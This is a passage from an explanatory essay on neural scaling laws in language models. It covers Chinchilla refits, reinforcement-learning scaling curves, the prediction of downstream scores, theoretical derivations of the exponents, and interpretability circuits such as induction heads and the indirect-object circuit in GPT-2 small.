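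The new formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla instead of 1.94, a difference of less than 2 per cent, but the parts of the sum changed much more. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves 0.16 for further training to remove instead of 0.25. The optimal balance between model size and data also changed. With the old constants, βB/D^β was 0.046 for Chinchilla and αA/N^α was 0.028, so by its makers' own formula the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants both terms are about 0.028, which fits the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used and that the 2022 team's other two methods had recommended. The new constants are still imprecise. The estimate of B, for example, is 2085 with a standard error of 1293.

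These episodes are evidence against treating the constants as measurements of nature, like the mass of the Sun, but they matter less for the practical use of the laws. Two formulas with different loss floors can give almost the same loss within the range of the data, and a developer who extrapolates moderately will not be far wrong with either.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely fit their own scaling laws when planning a model. They train a series of small models at several compute budgets, find the best size at each budget and extend the trend. They also fit power laws for settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text in each training step), and use small runs to choose between datasets. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common reference point, but later fits have found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. The ratio also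 takes only the cost of training into account. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run, so developers who expect heavy use often train on far more than twenty tokens per parameter.

All of this concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also spend a growing amount on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that scores well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the methods as "more art than science" and set out to find a law for this stage. After experiments on mathematics problems that used over 400,000 hours of processor time, they chose an S-shaped curve:

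R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C½/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C½ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and the second half followed it closely.

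The ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so developers who compared them only at small scale would have chosen the wrong one. The curve predicts only the pass rate on problems whose answers a program can check, not any other change that training makes to the model's behaviour.

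Forecasting the result of doubling a run's length is much easier than the 10,000-fold forecast for GPT-4, but in October 2026 it was still close to the limit of reliable prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both matched the fitted data almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less steady in coding and planning. The simpler formula must eventually fail because it predicts scores above 100 per cent, but runs of ordinary length end before the two formulas diverge.

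*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) says that scaling laws turned pre-training into predictable engineering, but argues that no such law exists for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. One difficulty is that the model trains on its own attempts, so the data change as it learns.

### Whether loss predicts abilities

People care about what a model can do, but a lower loss guarantees only that it predicts text better on average. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If such jumps are real, nobody can predict them by extending a curve from small models, because the curve is flat until the jump.

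Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers, or from tests with too few questions to detect small improvements. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. With 80 per cent accuracy per token, it succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, and with 95 per cent accuracy, it succeeds in 60 per cent. Accuracy per token improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gave credit for each correct token would show the gradual improvement.

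This explains some of the jumps, but later researchers found tasks that remained "stubbornly emergent" under other ways of scoring. Someone who needs a program to run or a proof to be valid also cares about the complete answer, so the jump is real for them even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. To predict the jump, they would need to know in advance which smooth quantity to measure.

Scores on multiple-choice tests should be easier to predict, but they have their own problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a score is calculated, step by step, for five model families and twelve question sets. A model first assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it might write. The tester then compares this with the probabilities of the other options and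 marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest.

On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer rose reliably with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When the researchers divided that probability by the total for the available options, this held for only about 40 per cent, and for fewer still when they marked each question right or wrong. The relationship weakens because these later measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model gives the correct option a higher probability but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options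 too, and the average loss doesn't include them.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often loss could be used to forecast scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a steady relation between loss and score that became a straight line after a simple transformation, and found one in 18 tasks (39 per cent). In the other 28, scores either fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

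The trends were fragile as well. On one reading test, which of two training datasets seemed better depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of common sense, one group's models showed an irregular pattern, while another group's followed a clean law. The count of failures may overstate the problem. For example, one study found no visible trend on a yes-or-no reading test because its models' losses were too close together, and a trend appeared when the range was wider. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement may overcome some of the difficulties.

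Two later studies had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. They worked at Apple and trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters. With the number of tokens per parameter held fixed, they used

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, and A and α are constants for each test. This is S-shaped on a graph of Q against the logarithm of compute. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve tests the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on arithmetic word problems.

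*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's scores. The network takes the scores from the first fifth of a training run, along with the model's probabilities for 256,000 separate words of text, and estimates the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the formula was given the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

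Because the formula was given the true loss, the comparison also shows how useful the loss is for predicting scores. On MMLU, the formula missed by 3.6 points, while always guessing the average score would have missed by 3.9. For these mostly small models, then, knowing the exact loss barely helped predict the MMLU score. A version of the network that was given only earlier scores, with no information about the loss, missed by 2.1 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging over all words discards information about what a model can do.

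The success of these forecasts complicates the claim that prediction is a sign of a growing science. The forecasts improved when the researchers replaced a four-constant formula with a network of 19.5 million parameters, which is itself hard to interpret. Such a network may predict correctly more often than a formula does while explaining even less.

### Whether anyone can tell where a law will fail

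The 2020 laws contradict each other at large scale, which bears on the third test. The compute law has the loss falling as C^−0.050 indefinitely. But in the recipe for efficient training, the amount of text grows so slowly with compute that the loss should eventually fall only as C^−0.03. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the laws to break down there or earlier. They also suggested that the crossing might mark the best performance that models of this type could reach.

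Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 440,000 petaflop-days, well past the point where the two curves were predicted to cross. But it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, while the 2020 recipe would have called for roughly one trillion. If training data grows as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla results recommend, the data law predicts that loss falls as C^−0.048, and the two curves barely converge. The contradiction therefore came largely from the mistaken exponent of 0.73 for model size. It correctly showed that some part of the formulas had to fail, but without a theory nobody could tell which part.

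Researchers found other limits only by testing for them. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their trend bends slightly, so the smallest models give different projections from the largest, and they left the bend unexplained. Hu and colleagues found that fitted formulas made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a scaling law separately in every setting, because nobody yet knows when one holds.

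The most serious gap is in predicting abilities that small models lack altogether. When fitting their formula, Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored within 5 points of chance, because such scores are too noisy. That is sensible, but it leaves no data to fit when all the small models score near chance. People who want early warning of a dangerous ability often face this problem.

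## Attempts to explain why loss follows a power law

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms that might let them derive the exponent in the power law for a neural network's loss, as Newton's theory let astronomers derive the exponent in Kepler's third law. Most of these mechanisms start from the idea that natural data contain a few large patterns and a huge number of small ones, so a bigger model always has more to learn but gains less from each new pattern.

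### The simplest derivation

Each item in a dataset can be treated as a point in a space. If the data are people's heights and weights, the space has two dimensions and the points form a long, thin cloud, because taller people tend to weigh more. Most of the variation is along the cloud's length, and a little is across its width. Statisticians can find such directions for any dataset from its covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of measurements varies together, and rank them by how much the data vary along each one.

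Suppose that the variance along the i-th direction is i^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. Suppose also that a model with N parameters captures the first N directions perfectly and misses the rest. Its loss is the variance it misses:

L(N) = Σ i^−(1+α), over all i > N
≈ ∫ x^−(1+α) dx, from N to infinity
= N^−α/α

With α = 1, the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A model that captures ten directions leaves a loss of 0.095, compared with 0.100 from the formula, and one that captures a hundred leaves 0.00995, compared with 0.01000. With α = 0.34, the exponent for model size in the Chinchilla formula, every tenfold increase in N removes 54 per cent of the remaining loss. The result depends on the variances themselves following a power law. If each were half the one before, the loss would fall as 2^−N, far faster than any power law.

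So the derivation turns one power law into another. Natural data do contain power laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) mentions the spectra of natural images and Zipf's law, which relates how often a word occurs to its rank among the most common words. But the derivation assumes that a network learns the directions in order and uses one parameter for each.

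In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) calculated the loss mathematically for a random feature model trained on artificial data with a power-law spectrum. Such a model passes each data point through many fixed, randomly chosen functions, and training adjusts only how it adds up the results. The calculation applies when both the number of features and the training set are large. The random functions extend the data's power law over more directions than the raw data had, and the loss then falls as a power law in parameters or data, whichever is scarcer. It is best to increase both in proportion, as the Chinchilla results also suggest. The loss levels off where the power law in the data ends, so predicting a plateau for language models this way would require knowing where the power law ends in natural text.

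### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to derive the exponent from geometry. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of one face under different lighting and from different angles vary in only a few ways. They lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with only a few dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that a network finds a d-dimensional surface of this kind and uses its parameters to divide the surface into ever smaller regions.

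If N parameters allow about N regions, each region has a width of s = N^−1/d. Many networks fit a flat piece to each region, and the error of a flat piece on a smooth curve is proportional to s². Squaring the error to get the loss gives

L ∝ s⁴ = N^−4/d

The exponent is 1 when d = 4 and 0.1 when d = 40. With d = 40, a model needs about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many parameters to halve the width of its regions. Sharma and Kaplan use this to explain why power laws persist over so many orders of magnitude.

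They tested the formula on small "student" networks that learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' activations and α from the losses, and 4/α matched d almost exactly. The match was poor in language models. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90, which would make the exponent 0.044 or less. Their theory allows this because a function with simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. In general, 4/d is therefore only a lower limit on the exponent and doesn't determine it. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 is even further above this limit and implies a dimension of about 12. Barkeshli and colleagues add that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth surface.

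### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues use the same sum, but over skills instead of directions. They suppose that a network learns indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α), and lacking any quantum raises the loss on those predictions by the same amount, then a network with the first n quanta has a remaining loss proportional to n^−α.

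If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is α. Data work differently. Suppose a network needs a certain number of relevant examples, τ, to learn a quantum. In a dataset of size D, the rarest quantum it can learn satisfies

D × n^−(1+α) ∝ τ

so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α).

To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 tasks. In each task, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the kth most common task was proportional to k^−1.4, so α was 0.4. The loss on any single task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. Abilities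 can therefore appear abruptly even when the overall loss follows a smooth scaling law.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of open models. On some tokens the loss fell at a single model size, but on most it fell at several, which they attribute to those tokens depending on many quanta. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any drop, sudden or gradual, can be explained by one quantum or by several. They also grouped tokens that seemed to draw on the same skill and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with about the right exponent, a result they call tentative.

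The formula for data is easier to check, because it always makes the data exponent smaller than the one for model size:

| Fit | Exponent for model size | Data exponent predicted from it | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted in 2024 | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

The predicted data exponent is too low in all three fits, and in two of them the measured data exponent is larger than the model-size exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

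### More features than dimensions

In the quanta model, a network leaves out whatever it has no room for. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) think language models instead represent all the features, which then interfere with each other. A model represents features as directions in a space whose number of dimensions is its width, m. Only m directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more than m features this way.

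If a feature is represented by a random direction of length 1 in m dimensions, its squared components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. A second feature lying along one of those axes therefore has an average squared overlap of 1/m with the first. If the loss comes from these squared overlaps, doubling the width m halves it, however common or rare the features are.

Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct data made of up to 10,240 features. By changing one training setting, they could make a network represent a few features cleanly or nearly all of them with overlaps. When a network represented a few features cleanly, its loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did, as the quanta model predicts. When the features overlapped, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law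 or linearly. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors these models use to score possible next tokens was roughly proportional to 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^−0.91, with a standard error of 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. Token frequencies fall with an exponent close to 1, so if models simply dropped the rarer tokens, extra width would bring almost no gain. This is good evidence against that version of the frequency account, though quanta need not be tokens. Liu and colleagues' own model leaves out the layers that process text, and they admit that they did not solve it mathematically.

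### How the four explanations differ

| | Main assumption | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Maloney and colleagues | Variances in the data follow a power law | Depends on how fast the variances fall |
| Sharma and Kaplan | Data lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions | About 4/d, or more |
| Michaud and colleagues | Skills are all-or-nothing and their frequencies follow a power law | α, from the skills' frequencies |
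| Liu and colleagues | Nearly all features are present but overlap | 1 for width, which is about 0.4 for parameters in the Chinchilla models |

The first two explanations are compatible, since the dimension of the surface may determine how fast the variances fall. Maloney and colleagues' theory and the quanta model imply different ways to divide compute between parameters and data. The equal exponents in Maloney and colleagues' theory imply that the best model size grows as the square root of compute. The quanta model's unequal exponents imply that it grows as C^(1/(2+α)), or C^0.43 with α = 0.34, so developers should gradually use more data per parameter as compute grows. Careful measurements have found an exponent close to 0.50.

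Sharma and Kaplan's theory and the quanta model have different implications for a model's individual predictions. If a larger model only divides a surface more finely, its predictions should all sharpen gradually, without the jumps that Michaud and colleagues found on some tokens. Changing the training data can distinguish the quanta model from superposition. Training on text with a different distribution of skills or word frequencies should change the exponent under the quanta model but, within wide limits, not under superposition.

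### Calculating exponents from text

Fitting α to a loss curve and calling it a property of the data explains little unless someone can measure that property separately. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the case where data are the only constraint. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tokens further apart in a text have less to do with each other. The strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)
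2. With D tokens of training data, chance produces spurious correlations of about D^−1/2. A model can learn to use only those correlations that stand out from this noise, which limits it to distances up to n* = D^(1/2β).
3. Seeing more context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens approaches its floor as n^−γ.

Putting n* into the last step gives

L − floor ∝ D^(−γ/2β)

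For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Ten times the data should then let a model use text from 3.7 times further back and reduce its excess loss by 35 per cent. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The exponents observed in language models trained from scratch on each dataset matched these predictions within the margins of error, except when the TinyStories fit included the largest datasets. The theory should fail at those sizes, because the distance over which earlier text is useful approaches the length of the longest passage the models can process.

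No earlier theory had done this for natural language, and nothing in the formula is adjusted to fit the loss curve. But the prediction still requires training at least one good model. Counting tokens is enough to measure β, but γ has to be estimated from trained models because there are too many possible passages of even ten tokens to count. Cagnetta and colleagues got consistent values of γ from several kinds of model, which supports treating it as a property of the text. Their tests cover distances of a few tens of tokens and leave open whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read passages of 100,000 tokens.

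Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data don't set the exponents at all. They attribute the data exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a network's final numbers into probabilities. As a model grows confident about the next token, the slopes that drive training shrink, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time. They add the 1/m from superposition, and a similar term for depth, on the grounds that many layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out:

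L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the floor and each c is a fitted coefficient. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow together, both grow as N^(1/3) and the exponent for model size is also 1/3. With the best division of compute, the exponent for compute is 1/6, or 0.167. The refitted Chinchilla constants give similar values for the three exponents: 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178. This is a weaker test than it looks, because Liu and Gore proposed their exponents after the Chinchilla results were known, and their main fits held the exponents fixed and adjusted only the coefficients. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37.

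Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and an exponent of 1/3 can't both describe an entire training run. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values apply early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that 1/3 applies later. Training repeatedly on the same text might test this explanation. Liu and Gore expect further training steps to keep lowering the loss, possibly even on reused data, once the data are varied enough. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, however, the limit is noise in a finite sample, which training on that sample again doesn't reduce.

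Simon and colleagues call predicting exponents in advance the decisive test of any theory of scaling. They count Cagnetta and colleagues' result as progress, but say it does not yet pass the test. They also remark that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, while Liu and Gore say that they are.

### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They joined about 8,000 points at random with some 50,000 links and recorded walks in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. They then trained a small language model to predict the next point in a walk. No statistic of these walks follows a power law, but the loss did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss far better than an exponential curve.

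Simple statistics explain part of this. If we estimated the probabilities of the walker's moves by counting, the excess loss would fall as 1/D, because more samples mean smaller sampling errors. The measured exponent of 0.75 means the loss falls more slowly than that, and nobody has derived this exponent.

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved closer to real language. The simplest text was generated only from the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens, later versions came from small language models, and the last was ordinary web text. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 for the pairs to 0.55 for text from a one-layer model, and was about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer model and web text. The data therefore influence the exponent, but the researchers measured these values after training and did not predict them.

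The exponent may also depend on how engineers set up training. In preliminary experiments on real text, the exponent for model size was 0.35 with the standard scheme for setting a network's starting values and step sizes, and 0.50 with a different scheme, though other settings also changed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling exponents, unlike the constants of physics, can depend on how people prepare the data and on whether a network learns its own features.

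### What the curve reveals about the model

The features in Maloney and colleagues' model are random, and training never improves them, yet the loss still follows a power law. One could argue from this that a smooth scaling curve reflects only the covariance of the data, and so is no evidence that a model has learned good representations, let alone anything like intelligence.

Covariance leaves out much of the structure in data. A computer can break photographs into patterns of light and dark, keep the strength of each pattern, and shift their positions at random. The resulting images have the same power spectrum as the originals but look like clouds. If the deflationary argument is right, a large model trained on these images would show the same kind of scaling curve as one trained on the photographs, even though it would learn nothing about faces or trees. Similarly, someone could invent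 a meaningless language with the same covariance as English, and a model could become excellent at predicting it.

A result from Barkeshli and colleagues fits this view. In two-layer networks that read at most 100 tokens at a time, they found an average exponent for model size of 0.354 on real text. That is almost the same as the refitted Chinchilla value, although such shallow networks are unlikely to reason well. Loss curves can therefore have the same shape, and sometimes nearly the same exponent, for models with very different abilities.

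The claim that covariance alone produces the curve is harder to defend. The random walks produced power laws even though the data's covariance had none. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula also depends on γ as well as β. β comes from pairs of tokens, but γ depends on how whole passages constrain the next token, so a meaningless language with the same pair correlations as English could have a different exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues also expect networks with fixed features to do worse because they can't quickly learn to use the context within their reach. In earlier work on artificial languages with nested structure, shallow networks and fixed-feature methods failed to learn even simple cases.

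A law can also be shallow and still constrain a deeper theory. Kepler's exponent of 3/2, for instance, rules out gravity that weakens as the cube of distance. Any theory of how language models learn must likewise predict the right exponents. For now, this requirement rules out less than it did in astronomy, because the exponents are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues compared their theory with an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, but fitted a formula with no floor on the loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues added one, the exponent nearly doubled and the fit improved almost tenfold. A theory whose α is free to vary could fit either value.

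The constraint also applies only to the quantities in the theories' equations, which are variances, dimensions, frequencies, correlations and network sizes. The quanta model comes closest to describing what a network can do, since it counts skills, but it doesn't identify the skills or what they would be used for.

### Whether anyone can derive the constants

Explaining why loss follows a power law is the second of the four tests, and scaling laws only partly pass it. Several theories yield a power law. For two modest datasets, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated an exponent from measurements of the text, whereas Kepler could not derive the 3/2 exponent in his third law. Newton later explained Kepler's exponent with a single theory, but deep learning still has incompatible theories that each match some of the data.

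The coefficients are in a worse state. Newton tied the constant in Kepler's law to the mass of the Sun, and no one has a comparable formula for the constants A and B in the Chinchilla formula. Liu and Gore think the coefficients now matter more than the exponents, because they settle practical questions. In their theory, the best number of tokens per parameter is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

where c_N is the coefficient for model size. An error of 10 per cent in the ratio of the coefficients becomes an error of 33 per cent in the amount of data a developer should buy. Liu and Gore get both coefficients by fitting them to finished training runs, and they leave it to future work to find out how the coefficients depend on the data and the design of the network.

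## Circuits worked out in small networks

Theories of scaling describe a network by its size and its data but don't explain how it arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mainly explain this with circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for this approach in *Zoom In*, mostly using InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They traced the inputs to a neuron that responds to cars and found that it combines wheel detectors at the bottom of the area it covers with window detectors at the top. They proposed that features are the basic units of networks, that the weights between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three claims speculative. Even the car circuit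 becomes hard to follow one layer later, where the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, an example of superposition.

### How researchers test a circuit

When researchers say they have found a circuit, they mean that certain parts of a network cause a behaviour and the rest contributes little to it. They test this by switching off a part (ablation) and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can also switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

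Researchers can switch off a part in several ways. The simplest is to set its output to zero, but later parts may depend on its usual level, so this can cause damage unrelated to the task. Many researchers instead substitute the part's average output over many inputs, which removes whatever varies from one input to the next. A third method, patching, substitutes the part's output from a different input. Suppose a model is about to answer "Mary", and a researcher patches one part with its output from a sentence about Anna. If the answer changes to "Anna", that part carries the name.

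### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, just as 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

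Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle and combines those of the two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). The angle-addition formulas give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

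A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 totals 1.4.

The interventions supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

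Knowing the circuit also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. In their network, this jump in accuracy came after about 10,000 passes through the data, as training removed the memorised answers, but the circuit had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. They could not predict when a jump would happen.

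Other researchers have since extended the result to networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of a single base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm, but only a few frequencies remained when the researcher arranged the numbers by exponent. Soares expects the inside of a language model to be a mess, and in this small case an apparent mess came from describing the network in the wrong terms.

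Angles work, but that doesn't explain why gradient descent arrives at them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished algorithm, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training examples. This is the kind of derivation Newton gave for Kepler's laws, though so far it covers only toy problems.

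### Induction heads

Language models predict words late in a passage better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning and measure it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They argue that most of it may come from induction heads. A head is one of the units in an attention step and copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

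Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together:

1. The first head adds to each token's list of numbers a record of the token before it. The list for "sat" now records that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most weight to the token whose record matches "cat", which is "sat". It copies "sat" forward and so makes it a more likely next word.

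The same mechanism works for sequences of random tokens, so it isn't a stored table of common phrases.

In models of many sizes, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and a bump appeared in the loss curve. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

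Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together but have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments that altered the models. Models with one layer never develop induction heads, because the mechanism needs two steps. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had only correlational evidence for their largest models.

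Later experiments have narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that when a prompt teaches a task through a few examples, the model depends mainly on heads that encode the task rather than on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that both kinds contribute and that, in some models, induction heads matter more late in a passage. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found separate induction heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

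Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and proved that its training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible parameters. In experiments, just three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. They also found that the time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long.

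### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a real language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. By patching attention heads and working backwards from the output, they found that 26 of the model's 144 heads, which fall into seven groups, produce most of this behavior.

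| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that record to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | Give the same signal by attending to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Pass the signal to the final "to", which reduces attention to "John" |
| Name-mover | Attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output |
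| Negative name-mover | Lower the score of the copied name, perhaps to limit the cost of mistakes |
| Backup name-mover | Copy the name if researchers switch off the name-movers |

The full model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit alone had a gap of 3.10, or 87 per cent of that. For this test, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but other names. The 87 per cent therefore measures the choice between the two names, not the model's ability to tell that a name should come next. They also left all the steps between the attention layers intact and did not explain them.

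When the researchers switched off all the name-movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent because, to their surprise, backup heads took over. This is a problem for ablation as a method, since a part can matter even if removing it changes little. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, so the account is far from complete.

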